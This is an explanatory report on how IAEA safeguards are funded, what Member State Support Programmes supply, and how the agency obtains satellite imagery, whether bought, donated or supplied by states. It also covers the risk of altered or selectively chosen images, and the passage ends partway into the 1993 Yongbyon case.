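# Member State Support Programmes and donated satellite imagery: how far the IAEA depends on its donors

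## How IAEA safeguards are organised and paid for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, affiliated with the United Nations. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear science and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspections, measurements and information analysis it uses for these checks are called safeguards. In 2022 the IAEA applied safeguards at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 188 countries, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress.

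All member states pay for safeguards through compulsory dues. A smaller group, with the United States well ahead of the rest, also gives money, equipment, specialist staff, training and some satellite images. Most of this voluntary help reaches the IAEA through Member State Support Programmes (support programmes), standing arrangements run by individual governments and the European Commission. Dues and voluntary contributions cover different parts of the work, and this division determines what the IAEA would lose if a donor stopped contributing.

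### What safeguards check, and who is in charge

The main legal basis for safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It obliges every party that had not built and exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 to forgo such weapons and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The five parties that had done so (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) let the IAEA into selected facilities under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials.

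Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the most common kind, a state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA verifies that the declaration is correct and complete. Checking that it is correct is largely accountancy. Inspectors count and weigh containers of uranium or plutonium, measure the enrichment of the uranium and compare the results with the facility's records. Between visits they rely on cameras, and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Checking that the declaration is complete is harder, because the IAEA has to look for what the state left out. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement when its secret nuclear weapons programme was discovered in 1991. Partly in response, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state supplies more information and opens more places to inspectors.

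The Department of Safeguards, one of six departments in the IAEA's Secretariat, carries out the agency's safeguards work. Some of its divisions each cover a region and send out inspectors, while others handle laboratory analysis, equipment and planning. Two bodies of member states oversee the Secretariat and its Director General. The Board of Governors has 35 members and in practice always includes the United States. The General Conference includes all member states, of which there were 180 by mid-2025.

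According to *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, a Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation guide by Mayhew and Kirsten, the Director General submits a two-year draft budget, a committee of member states negotiates it, the Board makes its recommendation in June and the General Conference gives final approval. They write that member states usually disagree over the balance between "promotional" work, such as nuclear techniques for medicine and farming, and the non-promotional work of safety, security and safeguards. A government that joined the IAEA mainly for help with cancer treatment therefore also has a say in how many inspectors there are.

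### Compulsory dues, voluntary gifts and a flat budget

The IAEA's core budget, called the regular budget, is funded by assessed contributions, which members must pay each year. These are set mainly by capacity to pay, using a formula that starts from a country's share of gross national income and adjusts it for debt and population. Under an arrangement agreed in 1971, poorer states paid a reduced share of safeguards costs and richer states made up the difference. Members began to phase out this arrangement in 2006, over periods of up to 25 years.

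The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to nuclear verification, the budget heading for safeguards (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). Anything a member gives beyond its regular budget contribution is an extrabudgetary contribution. It can be cash or in-kind support, where the donor bears the cost of a good or service directly and no money passes through the IAEA's accounts.

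IAEA members have held the regular budget nearly flat in real terms since the 1980s. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, traces the policy to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the major Western contributors that pressed for "zero real growth" throughout the United Nations system, regardless of what each organisation did. Under zero real growth, a budget rises only by an allowance for inflation. The IAEA's members have occasionally allowed larger increases. In 2003 they approved a real increase of 10 percent over several years, and the 2010 budget rose by 2.7 percent.

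In recent years the allowance has more often fallen short of inflation. The 2023 budget originally included a price adjustment of 1.7 percent. IAEA officials told GAO that inflation had cut the agency's purchasing power by 11 percent between July 2021 and October 2022. The Director General asked for a further 9.9 percent, and the General Conference granted 4.9 percent. Mayhew and Kirsten calculate that the budget rose by 6.6 percent in total, when it needed to rise by 11.6 percent to keep pace with inflation.

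For 2026 and 2027 members went further and agreed to zero *nominal* growth, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros as in 2025 regardless of inflation. That is €51.0 million less over the two years than the Secretariat had proposed in its zero-real-growth draft. The shortfall is roughly €17 million in the first year and €34 million in the second, because by then the budget has missed two price adjustments.

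Meanwhile, the safeguards workload has grown. In the foreword to the 2026–2027 budget, the Director General reports a record amount of nuclear material and facilities under safeguards, with more to come if governments build the reactors they have promised. The IAEA records planned activities that its regular budget does not cover as "unfunded" and looks to donors to pay for them. The unfunded sum for 2026 is €159.4 million across all its operational programmes, including safeguards.

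### Why donors may not pay for inspections

The IAEA pays for field inspections and inspectors' salaries exclusively from its regular budget, so donors cannot cover a shortfall there. Its officials told GAO that extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary and not guaranteed, so the IAEA cannot rely on them for a core function. Although the reason they gave was reliability, the rule also seems to help protect the IAEA's independence, because no inspector's salary depends on one government's decision to donate.

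Under this rule, a donor can pay for a training course or a new camera but not for the inspector who takes the course and installs the camera. The flat regular budget therefore limits the number of inspectors, however generous the donors are. Voluntary money goes instead to research and development, information technology, training, and temporary staff who are not inspectors.

Assessed money is also less dependable than the rule implies. Dues are payable within 30 days of the Director General's notice, but the main penalty for not paying is the possible loss of voting rights, which a state risks only when it is more than two years behind. In November 2025 the EU (2025) told the Board that late payments had caused a "serious liquidity situation". By June 2026 the situation had worsened. In *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the EU expressed deep concern at the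 Director General's warning that the IAEA could cover operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid for the year, including some with the largest assessments.

The Korea Times reports that the United States and China, which together account for 45 percent of the assessed budget, have increasingly paid late. The difference between assessed and voluntary contributions is therefore mostly legal, since states are obliged to pay only the former. A shortfall in either can leave the IAEA short of cash. Because the United States is the largest source of both, a quarrel with Washington could put both at risk at once.

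### How the support programmes began, and who runs them

The United States set up the first support programme in 1977, when the NPT was bringing in a wave of new safeguards agreements. During the late 1970s, safeguards became the largest item in the IAEA's budget. According to GAO, the new arrangement arose because the IAEA acknowledged that its safeguards had deficiencies that only new equipment and techniques could correct, and because its members did not want it to build its own research arm. They saw the IAEA as a user of technology, which they thought countries should develop in their own laboratories.

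Tight budgets only partly explain the IAEA's reliance on donors. IAEA officials name the policy of zero real growth as part of the cause, but the first support programme began eight years before the United Nations adopted that policy in 1985. Members chose to keep research outside the IAEA while its budget was still growing in real terms, so a larger regular budget would not, by itself, bring that research in-house. This division of labour still holds. In the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the Department of Safeguards describes inspections as regular-budget work and says that the development of its capabilities "depends heavily" on support programmes and other partners.

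There are now 24 programmes. The European Commission runs one and national governments run the rest:

- **Europe:** Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom
- **The Americas:** Argentina, Brazil, Canada and the United States
- **Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific:** Australia, China, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates
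- **Africa:** South Africa

Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Norway joined between 2021 and 2023, the first newcomers since 2013.

Russia and China run support programmes, so the group is not purely Western, but their part in the work is small. The work is counted in tasks, each a specific request for help that the IAEA makes and a support programme accepts. In 2022 the United States had 105 active tasks, Russia had 12 and China had three. All five of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states run programmes, so some of the governments helping to equip the inspectors face only limited inspection themselves. The great majority of IAEA members run no programme.

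Donors can leave when they like. The IAEA's web page for interested governments, *Member States Support Programmes*, lists "No annual commitments" among the benefits of setting one up. That freedom presumably makes it easier to recruit donors, but it also disqualifies their money from paying for inspections.

### What the satellite imagery unit does

A unit in the Department of Safeguards has analysed satellite images since about 2002. It works mainly with commercial images, though the IAEA does not pay for every image it uses. The work also draws on other outside help, and the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* lists satellite imagery analysis as one of 26 plans for which the Department sought donor support.

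Before an inspection, the unit's analysts study recent images of the site so that inspectors arrive knowing its layout and what has changed since the last visit. Analysts also use images to check states' declarations. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must describe each building on its nuclear sites and supply a map, which analysts can compare with an image. A building that appears in the image but not on the map needs an explanation.

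Satellite imagery matters most where inspectors cannot go. North Korea has shut them out since 2009. The bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 forced inspectors to leave that country. As of September 2026, they had resumed work at the Bushehr power reactor but were still waiting to return to other facilities. In such places, satellite images may be among the few observations the IAEA can still make. They can show digging, new roofs, traffic or steam from a cooling tower, but not how much uranium a building holds or how enriched it is.

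Newer sensors would let analysts see more, and the Department lists them among the 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside support. Radar satellites, for instance, can image a site at night or through cloud, and thermal sensors can detect heat from a working plant.

The Department uses the unit's findings when it evaluates each state. Suppose an image shows a new hall beside a declared enrichment plant. The analyst dates the construction from older images, then checks whether the state has declared the hall. If it has not, colleagues who evaluate that state compare the finding with all their other information: inspection results, the state's nuclear accounts, technical journals, and environmental samples, which are swipes of dust that may carry traces of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA can ask the state to explain the hall and, where its legal powers allow, send inspectors to look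 inside. The image shows the IAEA where to look, though many such halls turn out to be warehouses.

The IAEA draws its yearly conclusion about a state only after weighing all this. The strongest is the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which requires finding no sign of diversion from declared stocks and no sign of undeclared material or activities. Of the 134 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2022, 74 received it. For the other 60, the IAEA was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed, so it concluded only that their declared material remained in peaceful activities. It drew no conclusion for North Korea, which it could observe by satellite but not inspect.

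## What national support programmes supply and who decides

Under the support programmes, the Department of Safeguards decides what help it wants and asks governments for it, and each government decides whether to provide it. One example is radar analysis, which the IAEA's plans cover over several years. According to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2018—2019* (2018), a radar specialist from the Canadian support programme joined the satellite imagery team in 2015. The specialist was a cost-free expert, someone who works at the IAEA while a member state pays all or part of the cost.

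### How a request becomes a task

The Department first works out what it lacks. To set the priorities that the IAEA published in January 2026, it asked all its divisions which capabilities they needed to build or improve. Section heads and directors ranked these on five criteria: how much each would strengthen safeguards, how much time or money it would save, whether the benefit justified the effort, how serious the underlying problem was, and how soon the Department needed a solution. Senior managers then approved the list, which includes only capabilities that they expect will need outside support.

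Each entry describes a result and leaves the method open. One entry is the ability to measure nuclear material in closed containers at the bottom of a spent fuel pond. A donor with a new detector could offer to help, and so could one with better software.

Since 2001, the Department has turned its priorities into detailed plans every two years. The 2018–2019 edition has 24 plans, each for one field, such as seals, laboratory analysis or satellite imagery. They cover development work funded from the regular budget as well as work that needs a donor, so that governments can see where their help would add something and avoid paying for work that is already funded.

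The next step is a task proposal, a written request for one specific piece of help. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020) sets out the procedure. Department staff write the proposal. Once the Department approves it, a coordination team sends it to the support programmes it considers relevant. If a programme accepts, the proposal becomes a task, and each side names a person to run it. These two people agree on a work plan, write progress reports and meet at least once a year. When the task ends, the IAEA's task officer reports on what it achieved and how the Department is using the results.

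In the 2018–2019 plan, the Department assigned the Canadian-funded specialist to turn proven radar methods into routine products for the imagery team and to keep testing new methods, software and data. France, Germany and Japan supported the same work through a joint task, and the United States was recruiting an image scientist to help analysts get more information from radar and ordinary images. The Department wanted advanced radar techniques in its routine imagery reports by December 2019. In the next plan, it reported that it had met this goal and that radar had given it information it could not get before.

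That is the Department's own assessment, but its later requests suggest that it did value the work. In its 2022–2023 plan the IAEA again asked donors for staff who could process radar data, and in January 2026 radar was still among the capabilities for which it most needed outside support. Eleven years after the specialist arrived, radar analysis still seems to depend partly on donors. This is partly because each new sensor needs new methods, and presumably also because the flat regular budget makes it hard to replace a donor's temporary expert with permanent staff.

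### Who decides in Washington

The American programme has the most elaborate rules. The Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support, a committee of four government bodies, controls it. The Department of Energy chairs the subgroup. The other three members, with one vote each, are the State Department, the Defense Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear plants.

*U.S. Support to IAEA Safeguards* (2017), by the Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support, gives the subgroup sole authority to accept new requests from the IAEA and requires it to ensure that every task it accepts is consistent with US government goals. The rules do not define those goals, so members can presumably weigh diplomacy and national security as well as technical merit. The subgroup also chooses the contractors and approves the scope of the work, the deliverables and the maximum cost.

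When a request arrives, the subgroup checks whether a US agency is already working on the subject and, if so, asks it to take on the task. If not, the subgroup finds out whether an agency could adapt a current project or start a new one. It considers paying from the Program of Technical Assistance to IAEA Safeguards, the US fund for this purpose, only after these checks. This order saves money and gives the IAEA access to research it could never afford. It also means some American help is probably a by-product of work US agencies were doing for their own reasons.

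The State Department sends part of the fund's money straight to the IAEA, which uses it to buy equipment and services and to employ American-funded staff. These staff are either cost-free experts or junior professional officers (early-career employees, usually on two-year posts). The rest of the money goes through the Department of Energy to Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre in New York State. Brookhaven pays American companies, laboratories and consultants to do work for the IAEA, which receives the results as in-kind support.

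The rules favour American suppliers on both routes. The money should be spent on American goods and services as far as practicable. There is a "strong presumption" that the experts will also be American, and the subgroup expects to make few exceptions. A donation to the IAEA is therefore partly spending on the American nuclear safeguards industry.

The International Safeguards Project Office, based at Brookhaven, handles the daily work, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *U.S. Support Program to IAEA Safeguards*. Its staff advise the subgroup on each request, manage contracts and collect monthly accounts and quarterly progress reports. The office also keeps a liaison officer at the US mission in Vienna to find out what the IAEA needs. It can approve funding only for requests of up to $25,000 and for follow-on costs such as travel, and the subgroup decides everything else. Each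 month the State Department sends the IAEA a cable listing the subgroup's decisions. The office cannot close a task until the IAEA agrees that it is finished.

Under this procedure the United States cannot make the IAEA ask for anything, but it can turn down a request without having to show that it is technically unsound. The Department can then try another programme. That should work for a training course, which several countries could teach, but less well for equipment that only an American laboratory knows how to build.

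### The British programme

Britain has run a support programme since 1981, and its chain of command is shorter than the American one. Between 2016 and 2021 the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy paid for the programme, and the government-owned National Nuclear Laboratory managed it. According to the laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, the programme assesses each request against British capabilities and priorities before accepting or declining it. This test is looser than the one the American programme applies.

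One of its main contributions is information from two British Regional Information Collection Centres, which search published sources on the IAEA's behalf. Every month they send abstracts of scientific and technical papers in their original languages. They also write country profiles, regular updates on politics and security, and reports on request. The IAEA uses this material to survey a state's industry and nuclear research. The National Nuclear Laboratory writes that without such information the IAEA would have less confidence in its conclusions. This is a donor's view of its own contribution, but the IAEA's 2018–2019 plan also lists the two centres as a source of material in languages other than English.

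Unlike most other help from support programmes, these collection centres depend on someone choosing which papers are worth sending to Vienna. A camera records whatever is in front of it, regardless of who paid for it.

Britain has also supplied people. A nuclear fuel cycle specialist began a two-year term in June 2015 and wrote assessments that the IAEA used to evaluate states. A satellite imagery analyst started in January 2020. The Department of Safeguards selected both, and they served as IAEA officials, although Britain paid their salaries and overheads. Consultants, by contrast, normally stay on an outside employer's payroll and advise the IAEA part-time.

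Much of the British training requires access to nuclear plants. Twice a year from 2016 to 2019, British specialists taught inspectors and analysts to recognise the signs of each stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as materials and equipment. In a second course, also held twice a year, they visited fuel plants, reactors and reprocessing plants, where operators separate plutonium from used fuel. This course covered old technology as well as new because a state that wanted to hide a weapons programme might choose outdated equipment. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped travel in 2020, British nationals already working in the Department taught the first course, but the second could not go ahead.

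Under the British programme, former diplomats also taught senior inspectors how to negotiate with governments and plant operators. The laboratory at Aldermaston, which designs Britain's nuclear warheads, analysed environmental samples. The programme also supplied an editor for the IAEA's 2020–2021 plan, which contained the agency's requests to donors. The editor checked all 25 chapters for technical soundness and clarity.

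### Japan and the other donors

Japan's large nuclear industry makes it both a major recipient of inspections and a good place to train inspectors. It offers training on reprocessing, from laboratory to commercial scale, and the IAEA's 2018–2019 plan describes this as a long-term requirement.

Japan also helps train officials from other countries. Every state under safeguards needs an authority that accounts for its nuclear material and reports to the IAEA, and many of these authorities are small. Japan's Integrated Support Centre for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Nuclear Security works with the IAEA on courses for them. A Japanese and an American cost-free expert organised much of the IAEA's own work in this area, and Japan, South Korea and the United States provided most of the money.

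Japan takes part in the joint satellite imagery task that supported the Canadian-funded radar specialist. The task examines what nuclear processes look like in satellite data. The 2018–2019 plan lists a second Japanese task beside the radar work, but the IAEA's next plan titles that task "Digital Declaration Site Maps", which has little to do with radar. The joint task is therefore better evidence of Japanese help in that field.

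Other programmes tend to offer whatever their country already does well:

- **Germany** trains image analysts in software and opens nuclear sites to them.
- **Canada** runs site visits for image analysts and, with the United States, has worked on radiation safety training for inspectors.
- **Finland** advises countries that are planning their first nuclear power plant and helps the IAEA to assess its staff's personal skills.
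- **The Netherlands** supports training in satellite imagery.
- **The European Commission** adapted its news-monitoring software for the IAEA, which uses it to compile a newsletter for safeguards staff. It has also arranged a licence for satellite images.

This makes the help cheap to give, but the IAEA can lose it for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The Czech programme used to take IAEA staff to a working uranium mine as part of what the Department called a flagship course. The mine stopped operating, and by 2018 the Czechs were looking for a replacement course that would use a mining company's school instead of a mine.

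The donors to the more analytical parts of the Department include Russia as well as Western allies. In 2018 Russia paid for a junior professional officer in the section that studies published sources, and South Korea paid for an expert there. Posts from Britain, Japan and the United States were to follow.

### Help for image analysts

The IAEA buys most of its satellite images with its regular budget, but support programmes pay for most of the work to improve how analysts use them. The IAEA's 2020–2021 plan lists the following tasks, some under way and others only possible.

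| Kind of help | Task | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Software, Hardware and Database Provision for Satellite Imagery Analysis Support | Sweden |
| Tools | Signatures of Nuclear Fuel Cycle Related Processes | Canada, France, Germany, Japan |
| Tools | Digital Declaration Site Maps | Canada, Finland, Germany, Japan |
| People | Expert – Satellite Imagery | Canada |
| People | Expert – Safeguards Information Analyst (Satellite Imagery) | United Kingdom |
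| People | Expert – Geospatial Expert | United States |
| People | Junior Professional Officer – Associate Safeguards Information Analyst (Satellite Imagery) | United States |
| Training | Specialist Training for IAEA Imagery Analysts | Canada, Sweden, United States |
| Training | Training in Software and Hardware and Database Provision for Satellite Imagery Analysis Support | Germany |
| Training | Training on Satellite Imagery for Safeguards Applications | Netherlands |

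Many of the tools feed into the Geospatial Exploitation System, a platform that gives staff across the Department access to stored images and maps. The IAEA launched it in 2011 with help from support programmes and upgraded it in 2017. The site-map task is one example of such help. If states send their Additional Protocol site maps in a standard digital format, analysts can load them into the platform and check them against satellite images.

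Three-dimensional models are another tool, and Britain has contributed modelling skills that its industry developed while dismantling old nuclear plants. The models are useful when a state restricts access to a site, because inspectors then usually have only one chance to visit and can use the models to study the layout beforehand.

Donor-funded people do work closely tied to the IAEA's findings. The British expert who arrived in 2020 collected and analysed images, and the American junior post is titled "Associate Safeguards Information Analyst". Donors are not allowed to pay an inspector's salary, but they can pay for someone in Vienna to study images of the sites that inspectors visit.

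The training includes technical courses on mapping software and radar. Analysts also visit plants and walk round them with the operators to learn which features visible from above go with which process. Canada, Germany, Sweden and the United States have supported these visits.

Analysts can only visit the kinds of plant that some donor has and is willing to show them. The Department acknowledged gaps in this programme in 2020, and its 2022 wish list ranged from uranium mines and enrichment plants to factories that process phosphate, a rock from which uranium can be extracted. Even a full set of visits would teach analysts mostly about declared plants in cooperative countries, and they would still have to work out how a hidden plant might differ.

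### What the IAEA has asked for since 2022

By 2022 the imagery team's main problem was keeping up, as companies launched more satellites and other parts of the Department requested more, and more complicated, analysis. In its 2022–2023 plan, the IAEA asked donors for help with new kinds of images and with software to sort through them.

Thermal images were one priority. Commercially available ones were too coarse to show much detail, but the Department expected satellites due for launch before 2023 to provide sharper images.

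The Department also wanted to use hyperspectral images, which record light in many narrow bands. Different materials reflect these bands differently, so in principle an analyst could identify a substance lying in the open, such as mined ore. To do that, the analyst needs a reference library showing how each substance appears in the sensor's data. The Department asked donors for such a library and for training in examining small targets.

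The Department hoped to use machine learning to deal with the volume of imagery. It wanted to train software to pick the most useful images from suppliers' catalogues, flag changes at a site and spot differences between an image and a state's own map. It asked for a data scientist, a junior officer to develop the methods, and courses that would let nuclear specialists with no programming background prepare training examples. It also asked for tools that let users correct the software and understand its results, which is sensible because an analyst may later have to justify a finding to colleagues who evaluate the state.

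The Department requested credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, to process images and train models. It also asked for three servers, at least 300 terabytes of image storage, and an expert or junior officer to manage Jira, a common task-tracking program. Donors originally became involved to develop technology that the IAEA could not develop itself, but by 2022 the imagery team was also asking them to cover ordinary office work.

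The January 2026 priorities are less specific. One entry covers radar, thermal and hyperspectral analysis. Two others concern artificial intelligence, one for advanced tools to support verification and the other for training so that staff understand them. The Department has also started an initiative, SGAi, to find uses for artificial intelligence and set rules for it. Storage and cloud credits do not appear because the priorities describe results, and the Department leaves such details to its two-year plans.

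The plans for 2024–2025 and 2026–2027 do not appear to be public, although the IAEA (2024) published a revised list of top priorities for 2024–2025. Each plan normally reports progress on the one before, so without these plans outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the 2022 requests donors have met.

Under another of its 2026 initiatives, SGPartnerships, the IAEA is asking support programmes to become "sustaining" donors that fund a whole area, such as training or laboratories, over a longer period. Longer commitments would make the help more predictable and give donors fewer occasions to refuse. The IAEA is also considering a fund, or something similar, through which companies could give money, services or equipment. It would then need to decide whose gifts to accept.

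## Purchased, donated and state-supplied satellite images

The IAEA already has to decide which donations to rely on when it uses satellite images. It buys many images from commercial suppliers, sometimes with a donor's financial help. Governments, international bodies and companies also donate commercial images or licences to use them. Occasionally, a state shows the IAEA images from its own intelligence satellites.

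How the IAEA obtained an image makes little difference to an analyst counting trucks, but it matters more when deciding whether to trust the image. That decision depends on who chose the place and date, who knows that the IAEA was interested, and whether the IAEA holds the original file.

The original file is the data as the satellite operator delivered it, with a record of the satellite, the time and the angle of view. An analyst can use these details to measure a building or check that its shadow matches the sun's position at the stated time. An analyst can do much less of this with a copy in a briefing slide. Whoever made the slide may have cropped the image, added labels, or blurred it to hide how much detail the satellite can capture.

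| Channel | Who chooses the place and date | Who learns of the IAEA's interest | Does the IAEA hold the original file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images the IAEA buys | The IAEA | The supplier | Usually, but a streaming service may only let analysts view the image |
| Images bought with donor help | The IAEA, unless the donor places the order | The supplier, and the donor if it sees the orders | Usually, depending on who signs the contract |
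| Donated commercial images or licences | The donor, or the donor and the IAEA together | The donor, and often the supplier | Depends on the licence |
| Intelligence images shown by a state | The state | The state, if the IAEA asks for images or discusses them | Not necessarily |

Contracts and licences of this kind are mostly confidential, so several of these entries are inferences from how the image market works.

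### Buying an image and being shown one

A buyer can search a supplier's archive for an existing image or order a new one, which the industry calls tasking. The buyer gives the supplier an area and a range of dates, and the satellite photographs the area when it next passes over in clear weather. In its 2022–2023 plan, the IAEA said that it routinely buys images under contracts with selected suppliers, and that most satellites take images only on demand. Archives therefore consist largely of images that earlier customers ordered.

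The IAEA told its General Conference in August 2025 that it could now choose the most relevant images directly from a provider's online catalogue. It was also streaming images from the supplier's computers to analysts' screens.

A supplier of satellite images learns something about the IAEA's interests from every purchase. An order for a new image reveals the most, because it names a place and a date that matter to the IAEA now. A request for an old image reveals less, and browsing a catalogue reveals less still, although the supplier can probably record what its customers look at.

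The IAEA can also raise purchased images with the state concerned when it chooses. The IAEA (2026) reported to its Board that in February 2026 it told Iran that commercial images of Isfahan showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium. This revealed to Iran what the IAEA was watching, but the IAEA made that decision itself and presumably did not need another government's permission.

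When a donor gives money and the IAEA orders the images itself, the arrangement is much like any other purchase. A donor that places the orders sees which sites the IAEA is watching and could decline or delay an order. A donor that gives images or a licence normally knows which sites they cover, because it chose or agreed to them. The licence may limit how long the IAEA can use the images and who else can see them.

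A state that supplies an intelligence image chooses the place, the date and which of its pictures to show. The IAEA treats such images as third-party information, meaning information about one state that another state or an organisation volunteers. The IAEA's web page *Information collection and evaluation* sets out the policy. The IAEA first validates the information, then analyses it, checks it against information from other sources and raises any questions with the state concerned. Iran and others have objected to the use of such information.

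The IAEA says third-party information makes up "a very small part" of what it has, but a single intelligence image can start an investigation that lasts for years.

### Who pays for the images the IAEA buys

Donors pay for much of the imagery unit's training and software, but according to the IAEA's 2018–2019 plan, most of the money for image purchases came from the regular budget.

That describes spending, not the number of images. Donated images add nothing to the IAEA's bill for purchases, so the regular budget could cover most of that bill even if a large share of the images were donated. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most of the images were donated.

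It is less certain that the regular budget still pays for most purchases. In 2022 the IAEA still routinely bought images, but it asked donors to help fund new subscriptions and to provide any access they could to images or subscription services. It wanted more streaming services, and pre-2000 images from satellites that no longer operate, so that analysts could date older buildings. The IAEA's January 2026 priorities do not settle the question, because they give no breakdown of who pays for images.

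The regular budget probably still pays for the basic supply, and the IAEA probably looks to donors when it wants to add to it. With the regular budget frozen until the end of 2027, the agency will find it hard to pay for additions any other way. These requests do not prove that any donor paid. If one did, its contribution might matter more than its share of the spending suggests, since a single subscription can give access to a supplier's whole archive.

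### What donors have given

In 2012 the European Commission pledged commercial images of nuclear sites "of common interest" to the IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors check civil nuclear material in the European Union. In 2013 the IAEA accepted all the European Space Agency's terms and signed a sub-licence, valid until 2020, under Global Monitoring for Environment and Security, the EU's Earth observation programme, now called Copernicus. It then began to receive images.

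A sub-licence passes on rights that someone else has obtained, so the IAEA was using these images under conditions it had not set. The plan lists no other terms, such as whether the IAEA could keep the files after 2020 or show them to the state they depicted. The IAEA did not mention the arrangement in its imagery plan for 2022–2023, so it may have lapsed.

Euratom inspects inside the EU, so the sites of "common interest" were probably mostly European ones that inspectors from both organisations already visited. Images of such places are useful for planning a visit or checking a site map. They would help less with a suspected secret plant elsewhere, and the IAEA could hardly have requested images of such a plant under this arrangement without telling the Commission what it suspected.

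The British task UK D 1329 gave the IAEA "the ability to acquire non-standard imagery for priority tasks", according to the 2018–2019 plan. The IAEA did not define "non-standard", but the term presumably covers images outside its usual contracts, perhaps from another supplier or an unusual sensor. The imagery unit shared the task with the section that studies published sources.

The wording suggests that the IAEA decided what it needed and Britain helped it to buy the images. If so, the British task raises fewer questions about who selected the images than the European licence does, though Britain would still have learned the targets if its officials or contractors handled the orders. The IAEA said the purpose was to ensure the integrity and authenticity of satellite images. A second way to buy images serves that purpose because analysts can compare one company's images with another's.

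The clearest figures on donated images come from Fukushima. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016), an article in the IAEA's magazine, reports that the Department of Safeguards began collecting images on the afternoon of the earthquake, 11 March 2011. By the end of May it had acquired 157 commercial images of Japan, 130 of them donated through an arrangement called the Crisis Event Service.

Analysts first looked for damage at many Japanese nuclear sites and found it at several. They soon saw that the crisis centred on the Fukushima Daiichi power plant. Their work also helped the IAEA's emergency centre inform governments and the public.

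The Department therefore got 83 percent of these images free, when it needed them quickly. But the Fukushima accident happened at a declared plant in a country that the IAEA did not suspect of anything. Everyone knew where the IAEA was looking, and the donor had no obvious reason to withhold images. The case is good evidence that donors will help in an emergency, but much weaker evidence that the IAEA could rely on them for images of a hidden enrichment plant.

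### Altered images, selected images and revealed targets

Someone could alter an image before it reaches the IAEA, for instance by erasing a building. The IAEA's main protection is to buy from diverse sources. If a building appears in one company's image but not in another's from the same week, an analyst knows that something is wrong with one of them and can order a new image. To deceive the IAEA, a forger would have to make the same change to every company's images, including the shadows, even though each satellite photographed the site from a different angle.

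This check works only if the sources are separate. Two dealers may sell images from the same satellite, and comparing their copies would not reveal a change that the operator had made. A new image also cannot show what has since gone, so it can confirm that a building exists but not that a convoy stood beside it last month.

Comparing images from different suppliers does not help when a state has selected genuine images to mislead. Suppose a reactor runs on 30 days out of 90, and steam rises from its cooling tower only on those days. A state that has a picture from every day wants the IAEA to think that the reactor is idle, so it hands over only six pictures, all without steam. Other satellites passing over at the same moments would also have recorded no steam, so the comparison would confirm that each picture is authentic without revealing that the reactor had run on other days.

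The analysts can remedy this by choosing the dates themselves. If they picked six of the 90 days at random, they would have about a 92 percent chance of getting at least one picture with steam. A state could also select images to make an innocent neighbour look guilty. For example, it could supply pictures of a patch of ground before and after ordinary landscaping, and leave out the ones in between that show gardeners at work.

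The IAEA therefore needs to search the archives independently of whoever supplied an image. In its 2022–2023 plan, it asked for help with software connections to search many suppliers' catalogues together. But most satellites take pictures only when a customer orders them, so there may be no other image of a remote site from the week that matters. Satellites that frequently pass over the same place help to fill these gaps, and the IAEA now uses them, although their images often show less detail.

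A donor's choice of images can skew what IAEA analysts know even when the donor is hiding nothing. If a donor gives the IAEA images of European power plants, analysts will know those plants better than places the donor had no reason to photograph.

An order for images can also reveal what the IAEA is looking for. If a state learns that the IAEA has begun to watch a particular warehouse, it can move equipment out before inspectors ask to visit. To reduce this risk, the IAEA can spread its orders among suppliers, request a much larger area than it needs, or use archived images. It can also order images of many ordinary sites so that an order for a suspicious one does not stand out. The published plans give authenticity, not secrecy, as the reason for using diverse sources, but diverse sources would serve both purposes.

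Checking an image for alteration can conflict with keeping the IAEA's interest in a site secret. To check the image, the IAEA has to ask a second company about the same place and date, which reveals its interest to that company too. This hardly matters for a declared reactor, but for a suspected secret site, analysts have to weigh the chance of a forgery against the chance of a leak. An archive search is probably the safer place to start.

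### Yongbyon, 1993

The IAEA's investigation of North Korea began after the country declared its nuclear material in 1992 and inspectors' own measurements did not match what it had said about separating plutonium. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023), an article from a website that studies North Korea, describes the two places the IAEA then wanted to see. One was Building 500, next to the laboratory where North Korea separated plutonium, and the other was a waste site now known as the "Old Waste Site".

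Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, and samples of it can show how much fuel a plant has processed and when. The IAEA could therefore have used samples to test North Korea's account directly. American intelligence had found the two waste sites, which North Korea had tried to camouflage.

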